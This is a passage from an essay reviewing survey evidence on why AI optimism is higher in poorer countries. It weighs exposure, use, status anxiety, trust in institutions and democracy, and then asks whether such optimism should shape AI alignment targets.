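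This matters a great deal for the online panels, where the income gradient is steepest. They largely compare graduates in Delhi or Lagos with a broader mix of people in Europe and North America, so exposure must differ far less between the respondents than between the countries. The graduates might even be more exposed. Lewandowski and colleagues would put the Indian graduates' exposure somewhat lower, since they found that the work of managers and professionals differs especially widely between countries. Even so, most of these graduates have exposed jobs, so low exposure is a poor explanation for their optimism.

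### AI use by country

Actual use of AI also rises with national income, though unevenly. Economics Observatory quotes Microsoft estimates that over 60% of people in Singapore use AI, compared with around 35% in the UK and under 30% in Denmark. A survey backed by the Federal Reserve put the figure for American adults at 55%, but surveys and software records count users differently, so the higher figure doesn't show that Americans use AI more than the British.

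The gap between income groups is wider for Claude. In a World Bank comparison published by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, a score of 1 means that a country uses Claude as much as its working-age population would predict. High-income countries averaged 2.02, about four times the figure for middle-income countries, and no other income group reached 1. Computing tasks made up 48% of use in middle-income countries, so a small number of programmers probably account for much of the use there.

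Murugan and colleagues found that exposure predicts use very well. A rise of 0.10 in a country's exposure score, roughly the increase from Tajikistan to the United States, goes with 12 times as much use of Claude per working-age person. In Microsoft's data, the same rise goes with an increase of about 20 percentage points in the share of people using generative AI. But the exposure score added almost nothing to predictions that already took account of national income and the share of office workers.

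AI optimism is hard to explain with country averages because income, office work, exposure to AI and use of AI all rise together. A fall in optimism from poor countries to rich ones could therefore look like the effect of any of them.

### Users are more hopeful than non-users

Individuals who use AI tend to be more hopeful about it. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* describes a survey of more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries, including Germany, Poland and Spain. People who didn't use generative AI were more likely to see it as a threat to jobs. In the UK, 48% of non-users saw it that way, compared with 21% of users. Young and Mendez report in *What workers are saying about AI* that American workers who use AI on the job are also more positive about it than those who don't.

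So exposure and use should have opposite effects on a country's opinion of AI. Suppose the British figures held everywhere, and that 35% of people in a rich country used AI but only 15% in a poorer one. The share who felt threatened would be 0.35 × 21 + 0.65 × 48, or about 39%, in the rich country and about 44% in the poorer one. Pew found more fear in rich countries, so something else would have to outweigh this five-point difference.

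That calculation assumes that using AI makes people less afraid of it. Fear may instead lead people to avoid AI, in which case using it more wouldn't make them less afraid. An experiment that gave AI tools to a random half of a group of non-users, and surveyed the whole group before and after, could separate the two explanations.

Exposure and use can also both affect how much the same person worries about jobs. Everyone in Massenkoff and Huang's analysis used AI, and those in exposed occupations were still the most worried. A translator may worry more than a plumber because AI can translate, but less than another translator who has never tried it and doesn't know where it fails.

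### The study of 31 countries

The study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries found lower expectations of AI's economic effects in more developed countries. It offers three possible reasons, all of which Economics Observatory describes as hard to test.

One proposed explanation for lower AI optimism in richer countries is that workers there know more about information technology and are therefore more aware of its dangers. The Melbourne survey gives little support to this, since people in emerging economies were about as concerned about AI's risks as people in advanced ones.

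Another explanation is that each wave of technology affects different jobs. Earlier automation mostly replaced factory work, whereas generative AI does service tasks that are more common in developed countries. This is the exposure explanation again, which fits the labour data well but still does not easily account for Singapore or India's graduates.

The remaining suggestion is that workers in lower-income countries see AI as a way to modernise whole industries and make up for missing skills, while workers in richer countries think about losing their jobs to it. If this is right, the optimism comes from expected gains and has little to do with whose jobs are at risk.

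### More to gain where less is available

How much someone gains from AI depends on what they would have without it. Suppose an AI tutor is 60% as good as a good human teacher. A pupil who already has a good teacher gains little from it, but one who shares a teacher with 80 others might gain a lot. The same goes for a farmer who lives a day's travel from a doctor, or a trader no bank will lend to. Many of the Claude users Anthropic interviewed in Africa and South Asia described their hopes in these terms.

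Some polls support the idea that optimism about AI reflects expected economic gains. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tend to be those where most people think it will benefit their economy. The 2026 edition of the survey adds that many people around the world think their country's systems are broken and see technology as a short cut to fixing them. GZERO Media likewise links optimism in developing countries to hopes of economic benefit.

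Expecting AI to help the economy is very nearly the same as being optimistic about AI. Somebody who likes AI will probably express both views, so a link between them doesn't show that one causes the other. A measure of the economy that doesn't mention AI would be better evidence. WTOP's *Countries Record Varying Levels of Fear Over Automation, Study Finds* (2018) describes something close to this, a Pew survey of ten countries in which people's fears about automation were tied largely to how their economy was doing at the time. But if a growing economy is enough to make people hopeful about technology, the shortage of doctors and teachers may have little to do with their optimism.

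In the 2021 World Risk Poll, people in the poorest countries were among the least hopeful about AI. This is hard to explain if a shortage of services makes people more hopeful, because these countries have the fewest doctors, teachers and banks. One possible explanation is that few people in 2021 could have imagined getting medical or business advice from a chatbot on a phone. Another is that people without electricity or a data plan have little to gain from AI, even if they lack those services.

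### What happened when people got the tools

Field trials can show whether the hopes are realistic. In Kenya, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly assigned small-business owners to receive either a standard business guide or an AI adviser, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that they could message on WhatsApp. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024) reports that the adviser made no clear difference on average to revenue and profits.

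The average combined two opposite effects. Owners whose businesses were already doing well did about 15% better with the adviser, while those whose businesses were struggling did about 8% worse. Both groups asked it for help, but the struggling owners asked about much harder problems. It is difficult to give good advice on rescuing a failing shop, and bad advice does more harm when the owner has no money to spare.

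The results from Nigeria were better. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, World Bank, 2025) tested a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils practised English with a GPT-4 chatbot while teachers guided the sessions. English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, a large gain for six weeks, which would move an average pupil ahead of about 59% of the comparison group.

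The comparison group in Nigeria had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from additional hours with a teacher and a computer. A trial that gave the other pupils the same hours without the chatbot would show how much the AI contributed. The programme also relied on working computers and an internet connection, which many schools in poor countries don't have.

In both trials, people who started ahead gained the most. Experiments with office tasks have tended to show the reverse. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes one in which 453 professionals did writing tasks with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT wrote faster and better, and the less skilled writers benefited more. Murugan and colleagues cite a study of a large call centre, with most of its staff in the Philippines, where AI suggestions raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%.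 New and less skilled staff gained the most.

So the gains seem to depend more on the task than on whether the country is rich or poor. A call-centre worker who gets a suggested reply to a customer's question can see at once whether it helps. A shopkeeper who asks how to raise her profits has to pick out the good ideas from a long list, which takes judgement that successful owners already have.

A little evidence on wages comes from Klein Teeselink and Carey's study of job postings in 39 countries, cited in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*. In the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, wages rose slightly in jobs where AI could do the less skilled tasks. This is encouraging for workers who keep the skilled part of their job, but less so for those whose jobs consist entirely of less skilled tasks.

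These trials mostly support the hopes of people like those on online panels, who are educated, connected and doing fairly well. They give less support to the hope that AI will rescue people who have very little. But models have improved a lot since GPT-4, and advice from a better model might have spared the struggling Kenyan business owners some of their losses.

### Will AI widen the gap between countries?

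Many economists expect rich countries to gain more from AI than poor ones. Gmyrek and colleagues worry that in developing countries, job losses could also come before productivity gains. Workers whose jobs AI could automate, such as clerks, usually have an internet connection good enough for automation to happen quickly, while those AI could help, such as teachers in rural schools, often have none.

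Clerical jobs are also among the better jobs in poor countries, and in today's rich countries they gave many women their first route into paid work. Gmyrek and colleagues fear that AI will close this route before most people in poorer countries can take it. India and the Philippines are most obviously at risk, since both have large call-centre industries that serve customers abroad.

Poor countries can lose income even if AI replaces no workers at home. Tajikistan has little domestic exposure, with a score of 0.22, but people working abroad sent home money equal to 48% of its GDP in 2024. Most of these workers are in Russia, where exposure is higher. When Murugan and colleagues counted this money, Tajikistan's score rose to 0.30, and scores also rose in 17 of the 18 other countries where such payments exceed a tenth of GDP.

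The World Bank, quoted by Premier Media, is more hopeful. It says AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly improve electricity supply, internet access, skills and institutions. It also warns that gaps in these areas could widen existing inequalities. Fitzgerald (2026), in *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI*, reports that the bank sees a risk of more concentrated markets and weaker trust in public institutions where countries fail to act.

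Conceição (2025), who runs the UN office behind the Human Development Report, also thinks the outcome is open. In *Are we ready to meet the expectations of AI for development?*, Conceição argues that AI could either automate or assist with most jobs, depending on what people decide.

A wider gap between countries wouldn't prove the optimists wrong. If AI raised incomes by 10% in Kenya and 30% in the United States, the gap would grow, but a Kenyan who had expected AI to do more good than harm would have been right. Optimism does conflict with forecasts that people in poor countries will end up worse off than they are now, as Gmyrek and colleagues fear for some clerical workers.

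### How much each explanation could account for

In the online panels, about 15 points of the gap in optimism between emerging and advanced economies seem to be real after a rough allowance for response style. Exposure to AI probably explains little of this. Among the best-educated workers, the share with exposed jobs is about 10 points higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones. Even if having an exposed job made a person 30 points less likely to be optimistic, which is a generous assumption, exposure would explain only 3 of the 15 points.

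Expected gains could explain more of the gap. In the Melbourne survey, people in emerging economies were 17 points more likely to have experienced or seen benefits from AI. If seeing benefits made someone 40 points more likely to be optimistic, this difference would account for about 7 points of the gap, or nearly half of it. That figure is probably too high, because optimistic people are quicker to notice benefits, and the way people habitually answer surveys may inflate both measures.

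Across whole populations, the differences between high-income and middle-income countries are much smaller, and here exposure could explain more than expected gains. In Pew's 2025 survey, the two groups differed by up to five points in concern but not at all in excitement, so expected gains have no difference in hope to explain. By the ILO's figures, the share of jobs exposed to AI is 9 to 14 points higher in high-income countries. Under the same generous assumption of a 30-point effect, that would add 3 or 4 points of concern, which is most of the difference. But if using AI does make people less afraid, the greater use of AI in rich countries could cancel that out.

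## Comparisons within countries: status anxiety and trust in institutions

Exposure to AI seems to explain little of the gap between online panels in richer and poorer countries. But people can fear AI even if their own jobs aren't exposed to it, especially if the people who shape public opinion fear it. The status-anxiety explanation of the income gradient is based on this idea.

Lawyers, academics, journalists and designers spend years earning credentials that set them apart, and AI can now do some of the work that used to require those credentials. Rich countries have many such professionals, and a good number write, teach or report for a living. If they fear losing their status, they express that fear in their articles and lectures, and eventually the rest of the country shares it. In poorer countries, fewer people have professional status to lose, so public discussion can focus on what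 AI might add.

This would explain why pensioners, who have no job to lose, worry about AI. It would also explain why Americans, Canadians, Britons and Australians, who read much of the same news, are all so worried. But the fear would have to spread beyond professionals to account for the 15-point gap between the panels. If a quarter of a country's adults are professionals, and status anxiety makes each of them 20 percentage points less likely to be hopeful, the national figure falls by only 5 points.

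The explanation works only if professionals are more worried than other people in the same country, they worry about rank as well as pay, and the media pass their worry on.

### Are professionals more worried?

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* provides some evidence for this by comparing 37 countries. The average salary of a country's senior professionals in 2022 had a correlation of −0.44 with the share of people in the Melbourne survey who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. So people tend to be less optimistic about AI in countries where senior professionals earn more, and these salaries statistically account for about a fifth of the variation in optimism between countries.

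This is weak support. Senior salaries are high in rich countries because most salaries are, so the correlation may be mostly the income gradient measured another way. Like any comparison of national averages, it also can't show which people are pessimistic. And adjusting for the share of people with degrees, with no other controls, weakens the link with salaries enough that it could be due to chance.

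A stronger result in the same study points against status anxiety. Optimism was higher in countries where junior professionals earned many times the minimum wage, with a correlation of 0.64. If professionals feared losing their status, they should be most afraid in those countries, where they are furthest ahead of everyone else.

Surveys within countries are a better test, and they mostly find that professionals are more hopeful about AI than other people. In Britain, 58% of people who identified as working class said generative AI threatened their job security, compared with 32% of those who called themselves middle or upper class. The University of Exeter reports class differences in the same direction across the eight European countries in its survey.

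American workers show a similar pattern. *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, a survey of over 1,500 workers by the economic research group EIG, found that people earning under $50,000 a year were at least 13 percentage points more likely than higher earners to call AI a threat to jobs in general, and 8 or 9 points more likely to call it a threat to their own career. Service workers, such as those in shops and restaurants, worried more about jobs in general. Education made no clear difference. GeekWire reports that technology workers welcome AI on the job and transport workers oppose it.

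Low-paid workers may have good reason to worry. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research by the investment firm Apollo on pay in 321 American occupations. After 2023, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed ones. The gap was 10.7 points for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, and there was no clear effect on the highest-paid quarter. Only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed, so these figures could easily change with more data.

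The differences between countries also count against the status explanation. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a Pew survey that asked 32,330 adults in 20 countries and territories whether AI had mostly been good or bad for society. Education was clearly linked to people's answers in 11 of these places. Better-educated people were more favourable to AI in ten of them, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, and less favourable in India. If status anxiety caused the income gradient, education should lower optimism in rich countries and not in India.

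Pew did those interviews between December 2019 and March 2020, when people may have pictured factory robots rather than software that drafts contracts, so professionals might have become anxious since then. But the British and American surveys came after ChatGPT, as did the World Values Survey data that Flanders and Nungsari analysed. In their group of ten mostly rich countries, people with more education, money and professional standing were more favourable to AI, even after adjusting for their other values.

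There is limited evidence that professionals are gloomy about AI. One of Flanders and Nungsari's 11 profiles consists of very secular, liberal people who are open to foreigners and are common in Canada and Sweden. It probably includes many academics and journalists. Of those in this profile who had a view, 54% were favourable to AI, compared with 57% of everyone in the survey. But people with more resources were more favourable within this profile too.

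American graduates are also more likely to want tougher rules. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 survey in which 46% of graduates said federal regulation of AI wouldn't go far enough, compared with 34% of people with a high school education or less. Much of that difference arose because less-educated people were more often unsure.

The status anxiety explanation could still hold if most professionals are relaxed about AI and only writers, teachers and reporters are afraid. Ordinary polls include too few people in those occupations to test this, so researchers would have to survey them separately. This version also requires that the fear spread to other people almost entirely through the media.

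### Rank or pay?

Rank and pay usually rise together, so it is hard to tell which one a worried person has in mind. Savings offer a rough way to separate them. Lichtenberg cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the top fifth of American earners hold shares worth six times their yearly earnings, while the bottom two fifths hold shares worth about one year's earnings. Low earners worry more, which suggests that pay matters a great deal. If the top earners worried most, their concern would probably be something other than money, given their wealth.

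Some psychologists link status anxiety to inequality. People in very unequal countries have more to lose if they drop in rank, so they may be more alert to threats to their position. Shoss and Ciarlante, in *Are Robots/AI Viewed as More of a Workforce Threat in Unequal Societies?*, tested whether this applies to AI. They used interviews from March 2017 with 13,294 workers in 28 European Union countries, who said how far they agreed that robots and AI steal people's jobs and that they will destroy more jobs than they create.

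Workers in more unequal countries agreed more. Shoss and Ciarlante measured inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 100 when one person has all the income. Workers in a country ten points higher on the index scored about 0.3 points higher on the four-point scale of agreement, after adjusting for national income, education, age and whether workers thought a robot could do their own job.

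This is consistent with fear about rank, but Shoss and Ciarlante didn't measure that fear directly. People who placed themselves in a higher social class felt less threatened, and inequality had about the same effect on every class. If rank were the main worry, inequality might be expected to matter most to people near the top. National income made no clear difference, though fear was slightly lower in richer countries rather than higher.

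Inequality also doesn't explain the income gradient well. Brazil and South Africa are far more unequal than Sweden or the Netherlands, so on this theory their people should be more afraid of AI. Shoss and Ciarlante limit their argument mainly to developed countries, because people in poorer ones may take inequality as a sign that they can move up. That could explain why optimism is higher where professionals earn many times the minimum wage. But optimism in poorer countries would then come from a sense of opportunity, and status anxiety in rich countries would be at most half of the explanation.

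Even expecting to lose a job to AI doesn't reliably make people trust it less. In *Beyond the machine*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) surveyed 3,235 people in Britain and Japan in November 2024. In Britain, people who expected AI to replace their job trusted it about as much as others did, while in Japan they trusted it more.

An experiment could better separate the effect of rank from that of pay. Researchers could tell one group of lawyers that AI will reduce their income and another that their income is safe but people without law degrees will soon do the same work. If the second group became nearly as negative about AI as the first, that would suggest rank matters apart from pay.

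### Does fear spread through the news?

In EIG's survey, 42% of American workers called AI a threat to jobs in general, but only 24% called it a threat to their own career. Media coverage may explain part of this gap, since people know their own jobs at first hand but learn about the job market partly from the news. However, people also tend to rate their own position better than the country's on many other economic questions.

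EIG also compared how well different factors predicted worry about jobs. Pessimistic beliefs, such as thinking that good jobs are hard to find or that America no longer values hard work, accounted for 47% of the variation that its model could explain. Use of AI accounted for most of the rest, and characteristics such as income, education and type of work accounted for about a sixth. Gloomy news could contribute to those beliefs, but so could a bad experience of looking for work.

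Rice and Wu found that people who saw more science news were slightly more favourable to AI, although the link was clear in only three countries, Australia, South Korea and Sweden, all of them rich. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the news were passing on professionals' fear to people who follow it closely. It doesn't rule out an effect of general news, though, since people who already like science are more likely to read about it.

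Rice and Wu cite Sun and colleagues (2020), who analysed 1,776 articles about AI from four major newspapers and found more emphasis on benefits than on risks. Coverage may well have become more negative since chatbots arrived. But online panels already showed the income gradient before 2020, so negative coverage seems unlikely to have produced it at that time.

Comparing newspapers in, say, Nigeria, India, Britain and the United States over several years would be a much better test. If professionals' fear drives public opinion, coverage of AI should be more negative in the rich countries, and it should have become more negative before public opinion did. If public opinion changed first, editors may have been giving worried readers what they wanted.

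### Trust that someone will regulate AI

The rival explanation is that people are more hopeful about AI when they trust their institutions to deal with its dangers. Someone who expects the government to ban harmful uses has less reason to fear the technology, whatever their job.

In Ipsos's 2025 online survey, trust in government to regulate AI responsibly ranged from 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia to 32% in Japan and 31% in the United States. Averaging the figures in Stanford HAI's report for all 30 countries gives 61% for those the IMF classifies as emerging economies and 47% for those it classifies as advanced. Trust in government can also explain Singapore's optimism, which exposure to AI can't.

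Pew's whole-population survey from the same year shows a weaker link with income. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, including 71% who trusted it a lot. But about two thirds or more of people in Germany, the Netherlands and Australia also trusted theirs, despite Australia's high level of concern. South Korea is also an awkward case, because its Ipsos respondents were excited about AI but only 46% trusted their government to regulate it.

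Trust is a better predictor of opinion within countries. In 19 of Pew's 25 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely than those who were mainly concerned to trust their country to regulate it. The difference was 35 percentage points in Greece, where only 22% of all adults had that trust. It's unclear which comes first, though, since people who like AI may trust the regulator because they see little that needs regulating.

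Poushter and colleagues found that in most countries, supporters of the governing party had more trust in their country's ability to regulate AI, so this trust partly reflects feelings about who is in power. In the United States, GeekWire reports that Republicans were more sceptical of AI than Democrats two years ago, but the reverse is now true. Just over half of Republicans now trust the federal government to regulate AI, compared with barely a third of Democrats.

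The Republicans won back the White House in between, so trust in the government may have changed people's opinion of AI. But Republican leaders were also championing AI by then, and their voters may have adopted that view without thinking about regulation.

General trust in institutions also predicts opinion of AI. Rice and Wu averaged people's trust in their national government, military, news media, scientists and business leaders on a four-point scale. Each extra point multiplied the odds of calling AI good for society by 1.66, equivalent to a rise from a 50% chance to about 62%. The link was positive in all 20 places and statistically significant in 17. Pickering and colleagues found that people in Britain and Japan who trusted the government, university scientists and other people in general also trusted AI more.

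Trust in business leaders mattered most in Rice and Wu's analysis, and trust in the military didn't matter. So people's views of AI may depend as much on whether they expect companies to behave well as on whether they expect the government to control them.

None of this shows that trust explains the differences between countries, and Rice and Wu's figures suggest that it explains few of them. In their main analysis, 83% of Indians called AI good for society, compared with 57% of Americans, a gap of 26 points. Adjusting for age, sex, education, religiousness, trust in institutions and attitudes to science widened the gap to 34 points. The adjustment for religion probably widened it, since religious people were less favourable to AI and more Indians than Americans are religious. But if Indians were more hopeful mainly because they trusted their institutions more, the adjustments together should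 have narrowed the gap.

Wang (2025) also compared 20 countries and, according to Flanders and Nungsari, found that both personal and national characteristics affect how people see AI. Their own results on trust are mixed. Confidence in institutions was associated with favourable views of AI both in their group of mostly rich countries and in the group that includes Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. But when they pooled all the countries and accounted for people's other answers, having more confidence in the government than one's compatriots could be associated with an unfavourable view.

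They suggest that people can favour AI for opposite reasons. Some welcome it because they trust officials to manage it, and others because they distrust officials and would prefer a machine. Someone who has to bribe a clerk for a permit might well take the second view. If both reasons are common, a country's average level of trust will be a poor predictor of its optimism about AI.

### Democracy as an alternative

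A country's political system may matter more than how much its people trust it. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compared the Melbourne survey's results with an index that scores democracy from 0 to 10. People in less democratic countries were more likely to accept AI and to think it trustworthy. Taking democracy into account reduced the difference between emerging and advanced economies by 35 to 40%.

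The link with democracy held when Kiss and Rosa-García adjusted for income, education and knowledge of AI, left out China, Egypt and two Gulf states, or used democracy scores from 2017. They suggest that people used to unexplained decisions may accept them from a machine too. A free press may also print more criticism of AI, which could help explain the link even if professionals were not anxious about their status. With only 47 countries, it is difficult to separate the effect of democracy from the effects of other things rich democracies share.

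Kiss and Rosa-García cite Pham and colleagues' survey of 4,004 people in eight European countries. People in the countries with weaker democracies trusted government bodies more and felt more positive about AI.

### Which explanation does better?

Comparisons within countries support the trust explanation more than the status explanation. Trust in institutions predicts individual opinion in most countries where researchers have looked, whereas the status explanation predicts the opposite of the observed difference between professionals and other workers.

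Still, trust probably accounts for only a modest part of the gradient. In the Ipsos survey, trust in government regulation was about 14 points higher in emerging economies. If that trust made a person 30 points more likely to be optimistic, it would explain about 4 of the 15 points that seem real in the online panels. The true figure is probably lower, because the link must exist partly because optimism raises trust, and response style may inflate both. Expected gains could explain more, up to 7 points.

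Surveys that follow the same people through a change of government would help most. If supporters of the winning party become more hopeful about AI in countries where the parties barely mention it, that would be good evidence that trust in institutions leads to optimism about AI. To test status anxiety fairly, the same surveys should include enough journalists and teachers to report their views separately, and ask everyone how secure they feel in their social position and their income.

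## Whether a difference in optimism is a difference in values

Knowing why people in some countries are more hopeful about AI doesn't tell developers what to do about it. An argument that the gap should change the alignment target goes like this:

1. AI systems should answer to the people they affect.
2. Surveys of AI optimism reveal what those people want from AI.
3. The answers differ with national income.
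4. Therefore, an alignment target drawn mainly from people in rich countries misrepresents most of the world.

The surveys only partly support the claim about income, since the gap in optimism is much smaller across whole adult populations than on online panels. Opinion also varies so much within each country that, even if optimism did show what people want, a target for AI based on Canadians' views would misrepresent many Canadians too.

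### Answering to the people affected

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Google DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel and Keeling argue that developers must be able to justify an AI system's behaviour to the people it influences, who may have very different beliefs about what matters. Few would object, but this requirement leaves open whether those people should decide how AI behaves or experts could decide well for them.

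*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares the two options. One reason to let people decide is that they usually know what is good for them, though they sometimes seem to vote against their own interests. Another is Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. But real voters influence one another, and the same theorem could justify letting a large enough panel of ethicists decide. The theorem also assumes that the question has a right answer, and many people favour a vote on AI's values because they doubt there is one.

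Steingrüber and Baum find coercion a more promising reason. Suppose an AI assistant won't buy meat for a user because its makers disapprove of eating meat. The makers are coercing the user only if he can't easily get meat another way, just as a vegan supermarket coerces nobody when there are other shops nearby.

By that test, the same refusal can be harmless in one place and coercive in another. Suppose two mothers, each with a feverish child, ask a chatbot about the dose of a medicine. Marit lives in rural Norway, an hour's drive from a doctor. Akinyi lives in rural Kenya and has no doctor she can reach. If the chatbot refuses to answer, Marit can ask the doctor, while Akinyi has to guess. Steingrüber and Baum suggest making sure that people can always choose between several differently aligned AIs, but that would help Akinyi only if she could get and afford the others. Until then, she has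 a stronger claim than Marit to a say in how the chatbot behaves.

Having a say doesn't mean always getting what you want, even if most people agree with you. Suppose a developer finds that most people in some country want chatbots to refuse to give unmarried women contraceptive advice. The developer has learned what people there want, but not how the model should behave. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) also distinguishes describing a group's norms from endorsing them as a target, because norms can exclude or harm people. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public input, at least for some uses.

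### Optimism combines a forecast with a valuation

The weakest premise is that optimism surveys reveal what people want. To judge whether AI will do more good than harm, a person has to consider what might happen, how likely each outcome is, and how good or bad it would be:

expected benefit = Σ (p × v)

Here *p* is the probability of an outcome and *v* is the value she puts on it. She also has to compare the total with what she would have without AI. Only *v* expresses her values, but the pollster records a single answer, which also depends on the probabilities and the comparison.

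Suppose Marit and Akinyi have the same values. Each rates the right treatment for her child at 10, the wrong treatment at 0, and no treatment at 5, since many fevers pass by themselves. They agree that the chatbot is right 80% of the time. The doctor is right 95% of the time, and Marit subtracts 0.5 for the drive.

| | Marit (doctor an hour away) | Akinyi (no doctor) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 0.95 × 10 − 0.5 = 9 | 5 |
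| Relying on the chatbot | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Change | −1 | +3 |
| Accuracy at which the chatbot breaks even | 90% | 50% |

If a pollster asks whether AI will do more good than harm in medicine, Marit says harm and Akinyi says good. Their answers differ only because one of them lives farther from a doctor than the other.

Marit could ignore the chatbot and drive to the doctor as before. She is worse off only if its advice leads her to skip the trip, or if the health authority closes the surgery because everyone now has a chatbot. Both worries are reasonable, but they don't apply to Akinyi, who has no surgery to go to.

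Different forecasts can also make one person an optimist and another a pessimist. Akinyi's neighbour has no doctor either and shares her values, but she has heard of chatbots making up medicines and thinks this one is right only 40% of the time. For her, relying on it is worth 4, less than the 5 she gives to no treatment, so she is a pessimist.

People can also give the same answer to an optimism survey while wanting different things from AI. Akinyi and her sister are equally hopeful about medical AI, but Akinyi wants the chatbot to tell her plainly if her child might die, while her sister thinks it should ask whether anyone is with her and then break the news gently. The survey would miss this difference, which a developer writing rules for a medical chatbot would need to know about.

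None of this proves that values are the same everywhere. Marit may want a human to look at her child however accurate a chatbot is, and that would be a difference in values. To find out, researchers could tell people in both countries how often a chatbot is right and how far away the doctor is, then ask whether they would want the chatbot and how it should behave. In the Stanford discussions, Americans and Indians agreed on some questions about how AI should behave and disagreed on others.

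The argument is partly right about targets drawn from rich countries. A developer who has always lived near doctors might write a rule that the model should tell anyone with a medical problem to see one. This rule suits Marit but is useless to Akinyi. Both mothers might prefer that the model send people to a doctor if they can reach one, and otherwise give the best available advice and state how certain it is. Marit would then get 9 and Akinyi 8. So a model can serve people in poorer countries badly even if everybody has the same values, because the people who wrote its rules had different circumstances in mind.

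### Explaining away hope and fear

Some people discount one side altogether instead of asking what lies behind each answer. They might say that Akinyi is hopeful because she doesn't understand AI. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who know less about AI are usually keener to use it, which seems to support this view. The same pattern appeared across 27 countries when they compared Ipsos data with a national measure of AI education, skills and jobs. In their experiments, less knowledgeable people were more likely to see AI as magical and feel awe at it.

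People who knew less about AI were keener to use it, but they also tended to think it less capable and less ethical, and to fear it more. Poor information goes with fear as well as eagerness, so it can't be a reason to dismiss only the hopeful. Being keen to use AI also isn't the same as being optimistic about it. And when Tully and colleagues asked about tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, people who knew more about AI were keener to use it.

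People can also be informed about different things. Akinyi may overrate the chatbot because it writes like a doctor. Marit may know its exact error rate but have little idea what it is like to sit up all night with a sick child and nobody to call. An engineer can correct Akinyi's estimate of *p*, but Akinyi knows more about what the alternative is worth.

One could also discount her hope by saying that hardship has taught her to expect too little. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person has formed it to fit her circumstances, typically by wanting less. According to Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, the philosopher Jon Elster objected that such preferences aren't autonomous. The economist Amartya Sen worried that people who have had hard lives may put up with deprivation more easily than people raised in comfort. Nussbaum (2001) argues in *Adaptive preferences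 and women's options* that some of the preferences people actually have are a bad basis for social policy.

If Akinyi is content with a chatbot because she has stopped thinking she could have a doctor, her contentment is a poor reason to give her only a chatbot. But she may not have adapted. One way to tell is to ask what she would do if a clinic opened next door. If she would take her child there, she wants the same treatment as Marit but lacks the means to get it. If she would stay away because she feels doctors are for other people, that looks more like adaptation.

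Adaptation is also a rather poor explanation for hope, because someone who has scaled back her desires expects little from the future, while an optimist expects it to improve. Comfort shapes preferences too. Marit has always had a doctor, so she may insist on seeing one for a mild cold that the chatbot could handle well. Khader, in *Adaptive preferences*, warns that treating adaptation as a loss of autonomy encourages people to discount what the deprived say about their own lives. Khader would instead define adaptation by its effect on well-being and allow for cultural differences in what counts as well-being.

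Some writers discount fear of AI rather than hope. In *the privilege of pessimism*, Arora (2025) calls pessimism a privilege of people who can despair at little risk to themselves. Arora, an anthropologist, has spent two decades doing fieldwork in places such as Brazilian favelas and Indian classrooms. In an essay for the research centre of Translated, a translation company, Arora describes people in these places as "rational optimists" who see AI as a new tool for old problems like corruption and joblessness.

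Marit loses little by turning down a chatbot's advice. That may explain her distrust, but the chatbot gets one case in five wrong whether or not she is privileged. The theory that privilege leads to distrust also fits poorly with evidence from within countries, where low-paid workers tend to fear AI more than professionals do.

Hope can serve someone's interests as well, most obviously those of companies that sell AI. A blog post from the University of Manchester's Global Development Institute points out that digital technology can have life-and-death consequences for vulnerable people while helping companies and states to gain power. Citing Arora, the post blames technological determinism and "solutionism" for this, not hope. (Solutionism is the belief that social problems have technical fixes.)

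Arguments of this kind, which philosophers call debunking arguments, try to discredit a view by explaining where it came from. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* examines a version that traces views to evolution. Debunking weakens a view if the person would have held it whether or not it was true. If Marit would distrust any chatbot, however accurate, her distrust is no evidence about this one. But that doesn't show the chatbot is any good, which somebody would have to find out by comparing its advice with the right diagnoses.

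Trials can test forecasts in this way, as they have for AI business advice in Kenya and AI tutoring in Nigeria, but they can't show whether Akinyi is right to want bad news told plainly. So if she is poorly informed, that is a reason to correct her forecast, but not to ignore what she cares about.

### Risks that cross borders

Akinyi can accept the risk of bad advice for herself and, within limits, for her child, but not for strangers. Suppose the chatbot recommends antibiotics too freely. Unnecessary antibiotics help resistant bacteria spread, including across borders. If Akinyi gains 3 from the advice and a thousand other people, who never agreed to the risk, each lose 0.01, their total loss is 10.

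Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that agreement about an AI system matters most when the system can seriously harm outsiders. Disagreement could then lead to conflict, or let some people profit at others' expense. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that the parties would at least negotiate minimal safety standards in such cases. When a system has little effect on outsiders, people who disagree about it can each run their own and lose only the benefit of cooperating.

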